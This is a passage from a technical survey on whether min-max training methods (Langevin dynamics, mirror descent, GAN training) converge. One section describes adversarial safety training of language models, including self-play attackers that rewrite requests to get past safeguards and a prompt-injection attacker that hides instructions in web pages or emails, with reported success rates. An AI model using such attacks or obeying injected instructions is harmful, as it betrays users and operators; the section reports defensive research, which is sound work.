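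In higher dimensions, *Understanding GANs* (2017) proves that, under some conditions, alternating gradient steps converge globally for a quadratic GAN with a full-rank generator. *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* (2018) changes the direction in which the players move, and its method learns the mean first, then the variances, and finally the covariances.

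Lei and colleagues allow a nonlinear activation after the linear map, such as tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU. They prove that alternating steps recover the true $AA^\top$ if the data come from a generator of the same form and the noise has as many dimensions as the data. The proof depends on the specific generator and critic. They also consider games that are linear in $y$ and in the outputs of rectified linear units controlled by $x$. Deciding whether such a game has any stationary point is NP-hard, so a game can be intractable even if its payoff is bilinear in $y$ and a network's outputs.

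### From small examples to wide networks

Flokas and colleagues prove a general version of their result for payoffs $L(F(x),G(y))$, where $L$ is convex-concave and strictly so for at least one player. Continuous-time descent-ascent converges to an equilibrium of $L$ from every "safe" start, where each output can reach its equilibrium value without passing a point of zero slope. If $L$ isn't strict, adding quadratic penalties on the outputs makes it strict but shifts the equilibrium slightly. Unlike strong weight decay, these penalties don't force neurons to be identical.

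However, the theorem requires each output to have its own parameters, whereas the outputs of an ordinary network share weights. When Flokas and colleagues apply the theorem to the original GAN, their generator is a list of four probabilities, each with its own parameter.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Mean-Field Analysis of Neural Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent for Functional Minimax Optimization*, treat both players as distributions over neurons, without added noise. One of their applications is instrumental-variable regression. An economist wants to learn the effect $f$ of $X$ on $Y$, but hidden influences act on both. A third variable $Z$ is related to $X$ but not to those influences, so with the right $f$ the errors $Y-f(X)$ average to zero at every value of $Z$. The adversary $g$ looks for values where they don't:

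$$\min_f\max_g\ \mathbb E\big[g(Z)\,(Y-f(X))-\tfrac12g(Z)^2+\lambda f(X)^2\big].$$

This payoff is convex in $f$ and concave in $g$. Here $g$ takes $Z$ as its input, whereas a GAN's critic takes the generator's output.

The theorem assumes infinite width, continuous time, Gaussian initialisation, bounded and smooth neurons, and an equilibrium that the networks can represent. If each network's output is multiplied by a scale $\alpha$, the smallest squared error reached by time $T$ is of order $1/T+1/\alpha$. The theorem does not bound the error at time $T$ itself.

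The scale $\alpha$ also limits how much the networks learn. There is an equilibrium within a distance of order $1/\alpha$ of the initial neuron distribution. When $\alpha$ is large, this distance is so short that a neuron's output is nearly linear in its weights, and the term that prevented displacement concavity in the critic example becomes small. A large $\alpha$ therefore improves the guarantee but keeps the neurons close to their random starting weights. At $\alpha=1$, where the neurons can move substantially, the bound no longer goes to zero with time.

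Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis handle finite width and finite steps with a related argument. They derive PL inequalities from strong convexity in the networks' outputs, which works as long as the Jacobian of each output with respect to its weights has no singular value near zero. The initial errors must be small to keep the weights where this condition holds, so training has to start "mildly close" to equilibrium, as the paper acknowledges.

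The learner's step size is smaller than the adversary's by a factor of $18(L/\mu)^2$, where $L$ is the smoothness of the payoff in the weights and $\mu$ is the adversary's PL constant. The factor is 1,800 when $L/\mu=10$. The method is therefore another slow-learner, fast-adversary scheme. The theorem requires smooth activations as well as very large width. The paper's only experiment is a game of rock-paper-scissors between networks with fixed random weights, where the players adjust the networks' inputs.

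A linear critic makes the payoff linear in the generator's output, which removes the obstacle described above. *Understanding Overparameterization in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Balaji, Sajedi and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case for a generator with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed random output weights. With a quadratic penalty on the critic, simultaneous descent-ascent from a random start converges exponentially with high probability if the width is at least a constant times $md^4(\log d)^3$, for $m$ pixels and $d$ noise inputs. For 784 pixels and 100 noise inputs, that is about $8\times10^{12}$ neurons, ignoring the constant. But a linear critic compares only means, so a generator that always produced the average training image would be optimal.

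None of these theorems covers a practical GAN, with a deep generator and a critic that is nonlinear in the image. Balaji and colleagues also trained such GANs on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of celebrities, and found that widening the networks improved the images and made training faster and more stable. This is good evidence that width helps, but it doesn't show that hidden convexity is the reason.

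## Do the guarantees carry over to language models trained against an attacker?

The convergence theorem for min-max Langevin dynamics doesn't apply to language models. It assumes that the players follow gradients through a continuous space of choices, but a language model writes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary. If the length is limited, the number of possible sequences is finite. Finite regularised games have convergence guarantees for every payoff, whatever its curvature, but these assume that each player stores a separate probability for every sequence, which a language model doesn't do.

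### Moving probability directly

Let $V(i,j)$ be the payoff when the learner chooses option $i$ and the adversary chooses option $j$. Their mixed strategies are lists of probabilities $\mu(i)$ and $\nu(j)$. Developers of language models usually regularise with the KL divergence from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. With references $\rho$ and $\rho'$ for the two players, the regularised payoff is

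$$\mathbb{E}[V]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\rho').$$

If the references are uniform, this is the entropy reward up to a constant. The mirror step for the lifted game, with step size $\eta$, then becomes

$$\mu_{k+1}(i)\propto\Big[\mu_k(i)\,\rho(i)^{\eta\tau}e^{-\eta\bar V_{\nu_k}(i)}\Big]^{\frac1{1+\eta\tau}},\qquad \nu_{k+1}(j)\propto\Big[\nu_k(j)\,\rho'(j)^{\eta\tau}e^{\eta\bar V_{\mu_k}(j)}\Big]^{\frac1{1+\eta\tau}},$$

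where $\bar V$ is again the payoff averaged over the opponent's strategy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call this magnetic mirror descent, because the reference attracts the strategy like a magnet.

This step needed slow Langevin sampling in a continuous space. With a short list of options, a computer can evaluate the formula for each one and divide each result by the sum. Probability can move directly from one option to another, so the linear convexity that entropy always provides is enough here, although it wasn't enough for Langevin dynamics.

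### Matching pennies

Each player shows heads or tails. The payoff is 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. If the learner shows heads with probability $p$ and the adversary with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so this is the $xy$ game on a square. Both players show heads half the time at equilibrium, with or without entropy.

In continuous time, mirror descent without entropy circles this equilibrium forever. With steps of size $\eta=0.5$ it spirals outward, while an entropy reward with $\tau=0.5$ makes it spiral in:

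| Step | $p$, $q$ without entropy | $p$, $q$ with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.29, 0.87 | 0.40, 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.47, 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.89, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.98, 0.85 | 0.47, 0.51 |

The log-odds $a=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $b=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ show why. They follow

$$a_{k+1}=\frac{a_k-2\eta(2q_k-1)}{1+\eta\tau},\qquad b_{k+1}=\frac{b_k+2\eta(2p_k-1)}{1+\eta\tau}.$$

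Close to equilibrium, each step multiplies $a^2+b^2$ by a factor of $(1+\eta^2)/(1+\eta\tau)^2$. Without entropy, this factor exceeds 1 for every step size, as it did for plain descent-ascent. In the example with entropy, the factor is 0.8.

In the $xy$ game on the plane, the players kept circling despite the entropy reward because shifting a population doesn't change its entropy. Here, any shift of probability from an even split towards heads or tails lowers the entropy, so the reward pulls both players back towards an even split.

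### Guarantees for tables of probabilities

Let $B$ be the largest absolute payoff. For step sizes up to $\tau/B^2$, Sokota and colleagues' theorem gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu^*\|\mu_k)+\mathrm{KL}(\nu^*\|\nu_k)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu^*\|\mu_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\nu^*\|\nu_0)}{(1+\eta\tau)^k}.$$

The bound applies to the current strategies, without averaging over time. In the example, the bound on the error after 20 steps is 0.0026, close to the true error of 0.0022.

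Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, add a lookahead step, which allows step sizes up to $1/(\tau+2B)$. Each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta\tau$. As with mirror-prox, the number of steps at low temperature is therefore of order $B/\tau$ instead of $(B/\tau)^2$.

The number of options hardly affects the number of steps. Suppose each player writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so each has $10^{5000}$ possible responses. With $B=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, players who start from uniform strategies need only about 260 steps to bring the total KL error below 0.1. But both theorems assume that the players know the exact average payoff of every option at every step, and no computer could list that many options.

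Entropy would also be a poor regulariser for text. In this example, the most likely response at equilibrium is at most $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times as likely as the least likely one. Gibberish sequences outnumber sensible ones by far more than that, so both players would write gibberish. To get within a duality gap of 0.1 of the original game's equilibrium, Cen and colleagues' rule sets the temperature at about $10^{-6}$, and the temperature has to fall further as responses get longer.

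A reference policy avoids this problem, because a sequence that is improbable under the reference stays improbable. Unusual attacks stay rare too, because at the regularised equilibrium the attacker uses any given attack at most $e^{2B/\tau}$ times as often as its reference policy would.

### From tables to networks

Language models compute probabilities by applying a softmax function to adjustable scores, and Cen and colleagues point out that the problem is then no longer convex-concave in those scores. Even the entropy term has the wrong curvature in places. In matching pennies, if the learner plays heads with probability $p$ and log-odds $a$, its entropy term has curvature $\tau p(1-p)\big(1-a(2p-1)\big)$ in $a$, which is negative once $p$ exceeds about 0.82.

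This does no harm with a table, because the mirror step changes the probabilities directly. But a network uses the same weights for all its responses, so raising the probability of one response generally changes its answers to other prompts. Training therefore only approximates the mirror step.

The network is also trained on rewards for only the few responses it samples, whereas Sokota and colleagues' theorem requires exact feedback. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show how slow learning from samples can be when an adversary also controls how the environment reacts to the learner's moves. They measure regret, the learner's excess loss over the best fixed policy. In the worst case, the total regret over $T$ episodes of $K$ moves grows like $\sqrt{(SA)^KT}$, with $S$ states and $A$ actions at each move. With ten states, ten actions and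 ten moves, the regret per episode falls below 1 only after about $10^{20}$ episodes, ignoring constants. The result applies to tabular problems and concerns regret rather than finding an equilibrium, but an AI agent that reads content written by an attacker faces a similar difficulty.

Experiments are more encouraging than the theory. For games with several moves, Sokota and colleagues proved convergence for an algorithm that updates one table covering whole plans, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts each decision separately. Separate updates also converged in their tests on four small games, though they had no proof for this case. They then used their method to train networks on versions of Hex and noughts and crosses with hidden moves. After 10 million steps, newly trained opponents could exploit these networks less than they could exploit networks trained with two standard methods.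 One of those methods was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is commonly used to train language models. The networks trained with PPO didn't reliably become less exploitable with more training.

### Moving the reference

With a fixed reference, even perfect convergence leaves the players exploitable in the original game. One remedy is to replace the reference with the latest solution and solve again. Perolat and colleagues (2021) did this with regularised Nash dynamics, which adds the penalty to the rewards, and proved that it converges in continuous time for strategies stored as tables. In 2022 they used it to train networks for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence result is known for magnetic mirror descent with a changing reference or a falling temperature.

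Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, credit regularised methods with superhuman play in Stratego and extend them to continuous actions, such as the size of a bet. Each player chooses from several Gaussians. The choice among them is a finite game, and gradient steps adjust the Gaussians' means and widths. KL penalties pull both the choice and the Gaussians towards a reference.

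The penalty does something here that entropy couldn't. Between two Gaussians of the same width $\sigma$, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, so it pulls the mean itself. In the $xy$ game, solving the regularised game and making the solution the new reference multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by

$$\frac{c^2}{1+c^2},\qquad c=\frac{\tau}{\sigma^2}.$$

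At $c=2$ the factor is 0.8, so ten replacements reduce the squared distance by almost 90%.

Their theorems cover only one Gaussian per player, so games that require several have no guarantee. With a fixed reference, gradient steps converge exponentially if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh any curvature that keeps the payoff from being convex-concave. This is similar to the weight decay needed to make a GAN's payoff convex-concave. With a moving reference, the theorem assumes the payoff is already convex-concave, and such a game has a pure equilibrium anyway.

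In simple games with neural networks, the penalty reduced exploitability at least tenfold, but sampling noise kept the players from converging exactly. Kubíček and colleagues also trained a network for four days to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In 900,000 hands, it statistically tied with Slumbot, a strong poker program, winning 13.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand with a margin of error of 36.7 thousandths.

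### Language models as players

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023, which uses a regularised game without an attacker. Two copies of a model answer the same prompt. A separate model, trained on human judgements, estimates the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other, and this probability is the payoff. A KL penalty keeps both copies close to a reference model.

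The game can handle preferences that a single score per answer can't represent. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the equilibrium with a uniform reference gives each answer a probability of one third. With one prompt and a table of answers, the game is finite and regularised, so Sokota and colleagues' theorem applies. Munos and colleagues also proved convergence for tables, but their proof doesn't extend to the networks they trained.

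Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, do include an attacker. A single model plays both roles. As attacker it rewrites a request to get past the defender's safeguards, and as defender it answers. A separate judge model scores the exchange. The attacker gains if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. (Paulus and colleagues developed a related method, AdvGame, at about the same time.)

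For an idealised zero-sum version, Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, according to the judge. If some prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could always use that prompt to keep the payoff at its minimum of −1. The defender could then do better by always refusing, which never scores below zero, so the pair would not be an equilibrium. They state that this does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. The attacker and defender also share one set of weights, so every improvement to the attacker changes the defender too, and none of the convergence theorems allows this.

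Training took a few hours on four graphics processors. On four models that already had safety training, scores on tests of refusing harmful requests improved by 33% to 45% on average. The largest reductions in success rate, around 95%, were for undisguised requests, which rarely worked even before this training. For the Llama model, for example, the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The success rate of disguised requests to the largest Qwen model fell from 74% to 37%.

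Joint training also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks with joint training.

By the end of training, the judge rated nearly all the defender's answers harmless. But two automated attack methods that Liu and colleagues hadn't used in training, which also rely on a single prompt, still succeeded between 10% and 45% of the time against the three Qwen models. Different judges scored those tests, but the rates are too high for the defenders to have been near an equilibrium where no prompt works. The attacker in training may have failed to find attacks that exist, so its success rate is a poor estimate of the duality gap.

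*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project at OpenAI. The attacker trains mainly on prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. It earns a reward when an attack succeeds within the rules, while the defenders earn theirs for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. These rewards usually don't sum to zero, so the zero-sum theorems wouldn't apply even if the players were lookup tables rather than language models.

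The attacker faces a population of defenders. When it faced only one, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while several defenders with different strengths pushed it to look for each one's weaknesses. This is a practical reason to use populations, but a handful is far from the infinite populations in the mean-field theory.

Wallace and colleagues observed that training was stable but did not prove that it would be. In a smaller experiment with one defender, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, whereas cycling should have made them do worse against some earlier versions. This is good evidence against simple cycling, but the players were still improving, so they had not converged.

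OpenAI then used the finished attacker's prompts to train GPT-5.6. In a test modelled on a public red-teaming competition, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. Since GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks that GPT-Red had already generated, this result doesn't show that joint training reaches an equilibrium. On attacks and scenarios held back from training, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the failures may be grading errors, but an attacker could probably still gain a good deal by changing its strategy.

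## What happened when these methods were tried on real models?

Researchers have tried these methods on GANs and simulated robots, often with good results. But they usually trained only one or a few networks per player and added very little noise, so the good results are weak evidence that the convergence theorems work in practice.

### From mirror descent to a single pair of networks

Hsieh and colleagues started from the mirror step without the entropy reward. With step size $h$, the generator's next distribution is $\mu_{t+1}\propto\mu_t\,e^{-h\bar V_{\nu_t}}$. If it starts out uniform, applying this rule repeatedly gives

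$$\mu_{t+1}(x)\propto\exp\Big(-h\sum_{s=1}^{t}\bar V_{\nu_s}(x)\Big).$$

Langevin steps on the sum in the exponent would sample from this distribution. But each gradient would then involve samples of all past discriminators, so total computation would grow with the square of the number of outer steps.

To make this affordable, they replaced each distribution by an estimate of its mean. The resulting algorithm, Mirror-GAN, keeps one generator $x_t$ and one discriminator $y_t$. In outer step $t$, the generator starts at $x_t$ and takes $K_t$ Langevin steps against the fixed discriminator $y_t$:

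$$x^{(k+1)}=x^{(k)}-\gamma\,g^{(k)}+\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\epsilon\,\zeta^{(k)}.$$

Here $g^{(k)}$ is a gradient estimated from a batch of data, $\zeta^{(k)}$ is a standard Gaussian vector, and the temperature is $\tau=\epsilon^2$. A running average $\bar x$ starts at $x_t$ and moves 90% of the way to each new sample. After the loop, the generator moves 90% of the way from $x_t$ to $\bar x$. The discriminator does the same, but its steps go uphill, with the generator held fixed at $x_t$.

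This shortcut drops the sum over past opponents, so each player responds only to the latest one. It also drops the mixed strategy. In the matching game, for example, the adversary mixes −1 and 1 equally. The mean of that strategy is 0, which is the adversary's worst choice against a learner at 0.

The inner loop hardly samples either. Hsieh and colleagues set $K_t$ to $(1+10^{-5})^t$, rounded down, which is 1 for about the first 69,000 outer steps and then 2 until training ends after 100,000 batches. With one inner step, the two averages combine into

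$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.81\big(-\gamma\,g+\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\epsilon\,\zeta\big).$$

For more than two thirds of training, Mirror-GAN is therefore ordinary descent-ascent on a single pair of networks, with a slightly smaller step and some added noise.

### Mirror-GAN's results

Hsieh and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 units on artificial two-dimensional data, either mixtures of 8 or 25 Gaussians or points along a spiral. Plain stochastic gradient descent did poorly on the 25 Gaussians. Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, found the clusters but placed them slightly off-centre and made them too narrow. Mirror-GAN and a variant with a lookahead step reproduced the positions and spread better. All the methods performed about equally well on handwritten digits.

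The largest test used photographs of bedrooms and a standard convolutional GAN with half the usual number of channels. After 100,000 batches, the GAN trained with Adam produced only noise, although its images had been reasonable earlier in training. Training with RMSProp, another adaptive optimiser, gave good images and some blurry ones, and Mirror-GAN's images looked better. Hsieh and colleagues judged the images by eye because they considered the usual numerical scores unreliable. They did not estimate the duality gap.

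The added noise can't have contributed much to the results on the bedroom photographs. It started at $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, a temperature of $10^{-12}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for the artificial data and $10^{-6}$ for the digits. The temperature fell by a factor of almost 5,000 during training. On the photographs, Mirror-GAN also scaled the gradients as RMSProp does, because plain Langevin steps did not work well in the deeper network. Its advantage over ordinary RMSProp could therefore come from the averaging or the second inner step.

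Even the highest of these temperatures is far too low for the global theorems to be useful. For a payoff with range 1, the theorems' worst-case convergence times at $\tau=10^{-4}$ are at least of order $e^{10{,}000}$.

### Robots with an adversary at the controls

*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same algorithm to eight simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pendulum. An adversary partly controls every movement, so if the agent chooses action $a$ and the adversary chooses $a'$, the robot carries out $0.9a+0.1a'$. The aim is to train an agent that still works when the robot's mass or friction differs from its value in training.

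Each player was again one network, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The inner loop started with one Langevin step and could grow to 15. The baselines were descent-ascent with RMSProp and a version of Adam with a lookahead step. Each method trained for 500,000 time steps with five random seeds.

In tests with changed mass or friction and no adversary, the Langevin agents generally earned higher rewards than the baselines. They also succeeded on the pendulum, where an earlier robust method had failed. However, Kamalaruban and colleagues tuned the noise separately for each task, and they tried 24 combinations of weight noise and action noise for the Langevin method but only six levels of action noise for each baseline. The selected starting temperatures ranged from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-4}$, so no single temperature suited all the tasks.

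A further experiment casts doubt on the equilibrium as the explanation. Agents trained without an adversary, using a single noisy step per update, did as well as or better than baselines trained against one. Since there is no game to solve without an opponent, the noise in the weights may instead help an agent explore, or favour solutions that tolerate small changes.

Kamalaruban and colleagues do give a theoretical reason to add noise in games. In

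$$V(x,y)=x^2y^2-xy,$$

with both players choosing from $[-2,2]$, the origin is an equilibrium. Both gradients also vanish along the curve $xy=\frac12$, where there is no equilibrium. Noiseless descent-ascent gets stuck on this curve from any start with $xy>\frac12$. With noise level $\epsilon=1$, two steps from the curve reduce the expected value of $xy$ by

$$4\eta^2\big(\eta(x^2+y^2)+14\eta^2\big).$$

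At $x=y=1/\sqrt2$ and step size $\eta=0.1$, this is 0.0096. But the simulations of this game used $\epsilon=0.01$, for which the same calculation gives a reduction of only about $4\times10^{-7}$. The simulated players still escaped after staying near the curve for a while, so noise can help at that level too, but the two-step calculation doesn't explain how quickly they escaped.

### Real populations on small problems

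Tests with sizable populations of particles have mostly used games with few parameters. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues generated random polynomial payoffs on spheres and ran 50 or 100 particles per player for 30,000 steps. They compared three methods: Langevin descent-ascent, their own noiseless method that both moves and reweights particles, and mirror descent that only reweights particles at fixed positions.

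They also estimated the duality gap by searching for each player's best response from 2,000 random starting points and keeping the best result. This search can miss a better response, so the estimate is a lower bound. In low dimensions, mirror descent did as well as the noiseless moving particles. In high dimensions, it did much worse than both methods with moving particles, and the noiseless one had the smallest gap throughout. Doubling the population from 50 to 100 made little difference. These results are the best evidence that moving the particles is worthwhile and that a modest population can be enough, but they don't favour Langevin noise.

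Ma and Ying tested their two-loop method, which brings the adversary's particles close to a best response before each learner step. One test used the payoff $\sin(2\pi x)\sin(2\pi y)$ on a one-dimensional torus, with all particles starting in the first quarter of it. They gave plain Langevin descent-ascent up to ten times as many outer steps to compensate for the two-loop method's extra inner steps. The methods did about equally well at high temperature, but the two-loop method was much more accurate at low temperature. With large steps, plain descent-ascent tended to do better.

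However, the equilibrium of this game is uniform for both players, and noise alone would spread the particles uniformly even if the payoff were zero. The test therefore shows whether the interaction keeps the players away from equilibrium, but not whether a method can find good candidates among many bad ones. On polynomial games similar to those of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, the two methods had comparable duality gaps.

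Kim and colleagues chose a one-dimensional game where the players do need to randomise:

$$V(x,y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-y)^2}}.$$

As in the matching game, the learner tries to get close to the adversary, and the adversary tries to get away. With 1,000 particles per player and a temperature of 0.01, the averaged-gradient and best-response methods reached similar distributions. Plain Langevin descent-ascent settled faster, but on a different distribution. Its error was the lowest at first, but both other methods later reached lower errors. Since the only stationary point of the infinite-population dynamics is the regularised equilibrium, plain descent-ascent must either have been drifting very slowly or have settled away from that equilibrium because of its finite steps and population.

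*PAPAL* (2023) stays closer to the theory than Mirror-GAN. Its algorithm keeps a population of particles for each player, draws fresh starting particles in every outer step, and runs a full inner sampling loop. It returns both populations as the estimated equilibrium instead of averaging each into one network. This avoids Mirror-GAN's shortcuts, but with large networks, the inner loop would have to train a whole population again at every outer step.

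### Mixtures of GANs

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also trained mixtures of Wasserstein GANs, using the weighted method without Langevin noise. To produce an image, the mixture picks a generator at random according to the weights. On eight two-dimensional Gaussian clusters, a mixture trained faster than a single generator when each generator was too simple to fit the data alone. With four-layer generators, which can each fit all eight clusters, a mixture did no better than a single generator.

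The experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 used residual networks, which are a deeper convolutional design, and replaced the gradient steps with Adam plus a lookahead. With more than five generators and more than two discriminators, the mixture trained about as fast as an ordinary GAN. Reweighting the networks improved the results slightly. Different generators specialised in different kinds of image, which could be useful for sorting unlabelled data. The CIFAR-10 results were measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of real and generated images and is lower for better ones. FID doesn't measure how much either player could gain by deviating.

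Ma and Ying trained five generators against five discriminators with their two-loop Langevin method. The mixtures learned two-dimensional data with four or eight clusters. They also tested $d$-dimensional data with $d$ clusters, one along each axis at distance 1 from the origin. After 10,000 steps, the average squared distance from a generated point to the nearest cluster centre was between 0.3 and 0.5. They give 0.1 as the ideal, and a generator that always outputs the origin would score 1, so the mixture had clearly learned something but was far from a good fit.

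Both papers acknowledge that the approach is hard to scale. Each particle is a complete network, and Ma and Ying call the resources needed to train many large generators and discriminators "formidable". Five networks per player is also far fewer than the trillions that the theorem of Cai and colleagues would require for million-parameter networks, although that requirement is very pessimistic.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to run Langevin min-max dynamics on much larger networks. Liu et al. and Seo et al. both name GANs as a motivation, but their main results are theorems.

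### Why batch noise can't replace Langevin noise

Ordinary training is already noisy, because each gradient comes from a random batch of data. It would be convenient if this noise could provide the entropy regularisation for free. Suppose the gradient on a single example has covariance $\Sigma(x)$ and a batch contains $B$ examples. The random part of one step of size $\eta$ then has covariance

$$\frac{\eta^2}{B}\,\Sigma(x),\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad 2\tau\eta\,I$$

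for Langevin noise. The two agree only if $\Sigma(x)=\frac{2B\tau}{\eta}I$ at every $x$. Gradient noise would have to be equally strong in all directions and everywhere in parameter space. For a fixed $\Sigma$, its effective temperature is also proportional to the step size, so it vanishes in the continuous-time limit that most of the theorems describe.

The direction of the noise affects where the candidates end up. In a bowl with curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another, Langevin sampling gives variances $\tau$ and $\tau/100$, which match the Gibbs formula. In linear regression with independent errors of constant variance, the gradient noise at the minimum is proportional to the curvature. With small steps, this noise gives equal variances in both directions, so the candidates spread into a different distribution from the one that the entropy reward selects.

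In a GAN, batch noise can also vanish for one player. In the small Wasserstein GAN that reduces to the $xy$ game, the payoff on one data point $s$ and one noise input $\xi$ is $y(s-x\xi)$, so the gradients have variances

$$\frac{y^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}{B}\ \text{ in }x,\qquad \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)+x^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}{B}\ \text{ in }y.$$

At the equilibrium $y=0$, the generator gets no noise, while the critic still does. Langevin dynamics would add the same noise to both.

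Training all of a population's candidates on the same batches creates another problem, because two candidates with identical weights receive identical gradients and never separate. In the theory, every particle has its own independent noise, which spreads the population out. Separate batches would make the noise independent, but its size and shape would still differ from what the theory requires.

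This is why Liu and colleagues' algorithm adds Gaussian noise on top of the batch noise. In Mirror-GAN's bedroom experiment, the batch noise was probably larger than the added Gaussian noise. Ignoring RMSProp's rescaling, the batch noise is larger for any weight whose gradient varies by more than about 0.00014 between batches.

### How people train generators against a discriminator now

Recent adversarial training of image generators relies on better losses, penalties and starting points. Huang and colleagues reported that R3GAN, discussed earlier, reached an FID of 1.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.42 for the older and more complicated StyleGAN2 with data augmentation. R3GAN trains one generator against one discriminator, with no entropy reward.

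Adversarial losses are also used to speed up diffusion models, which normally generate an image by removing noise over many steps. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023), Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues trained a student model to imitate a slower diffusion model while also fooling a discriminator. The student generates an image in one to four steps. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025), Lin, Xia and colleagues took a pretrained diffusion model and continued training it adversarially, directly against real data. The resulting model generates two seconds of high-definition video in a single step. They stabilised training with an approximation of the $R_1$ gradient penalty.

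Neither of these diffusion methods computes an entropy-regularised equilibrium. In both, the generator starts from a pretrained model that already produces good images or video, so it needs much less improvement from adversarial training than a GAN generator that starts from random weights. Local convergence results may be more relevant here than global ones, but only if training starts inside the region they cover, and their proofs don't show how to check this for a large network.

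## If the equilibrium were reached, would the trained model be good?

The trained model could still be poor, even at an exact equilibrium of the original game. The theorems on Langevin dynamics show only that the algorithm converges to the equilibrium of the game it is given. They don't show that this equilibrium is what the designer wanted, even on the training data, or that the model works on new data. Temperature also shifts the regularised equilibrium away from that of the original game.

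### A short list of images can satisfy a discriminator

The original argument that the best generator reproduces the data assumes infinite data and a discriminator of unlimited size. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017), Arora, Ge and colleagues asked what happens without these assumptions.

With finite data and an unlimited discriminator, the optimal generator memorises the training set. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a continuous distribution and any finite set of its samples is $\log 2$, the largest possible value, so a generator that has learned the true distribution gets the worst possible score against the training set.

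A discriminator of limited size has the opposite weakness. Suppose it has $p$ parameters in a ball of radius 1, and its output lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most $L$ times the change in the parameters. What it can detect is the neural net distance,

$$d(\mu,\nu)=\max_y\big|\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[D_y(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}[D_y(s)]\big|.$$

Draw $m$ images from the data distribution and let the generator produce only those. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one fixed discriminator's average score on the list is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. A grid of $(1+8L/\varepsilon)^p$ discriminators is fine enough that every other discriminator's scores are within $\varepsilon/4$ of those of one on the grid. Adding up the failure probabilities over the grid shows that, once $m$ is slightly above

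$$\frac{2p}{\varepsilon^2}\log\Big(1+\frac{8L}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

very probably no discriminator of this size can separate the list from the full distribution by more than $\varepsilon$. Giving the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because its size is what limits it. The images on the list needn't come from the training set either, so checking for memorised images would not reveal the problem.

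For a million parameters, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the list has about 900 million images, far more than most training sets contain. The theorem shows that a small duality gap doesn't guarantee diversity, but with a list this long, it doesn't show on its own that real GANs lack diversity.

The same counting argument also shows that, with enough training images, the neural net distance on the training set is close to that on the whole data distribution. A generator that achieves a small distance in training therefore also achieves a small distance on new data. But the number of images needed is again of order $p/\varepsilon^2$, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a million-parameter discriminator trained on 60,000 images.

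### Mixtures of generators

Arora and colleagues also proved that a finite mixture of generators can approximate an equilibrium. They assume that, for any image, some generator produces that image with almost no variation. An infinite mixture of such generators can then reproduce the data distribution. Drawing $T$ generators at random from this mixture, with $T$ again of order $p/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithms, gives a finite mixture that the discriminator can barely distinguish from the data. This finite mixture and a discriminator that always outputs one half form an equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$.

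An extra layer that selects one of the generators at random and switches off the others can also turn the mixture into a single network. This network has on the order of $p^2/\varepsilon^2$ parameters, and the game then has an approximate pure equilibrium. The network is much smaller than one of exponential size, but for a million-parameter discriminator and $\varepsilon=0.1$ it still has about $10^{14}$ parameters.

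In the proof, each generator in the mixture produces essentially one image, so the approximate equilibrium is a list of images. It may model the data poorly even though it is a good solution of the game.

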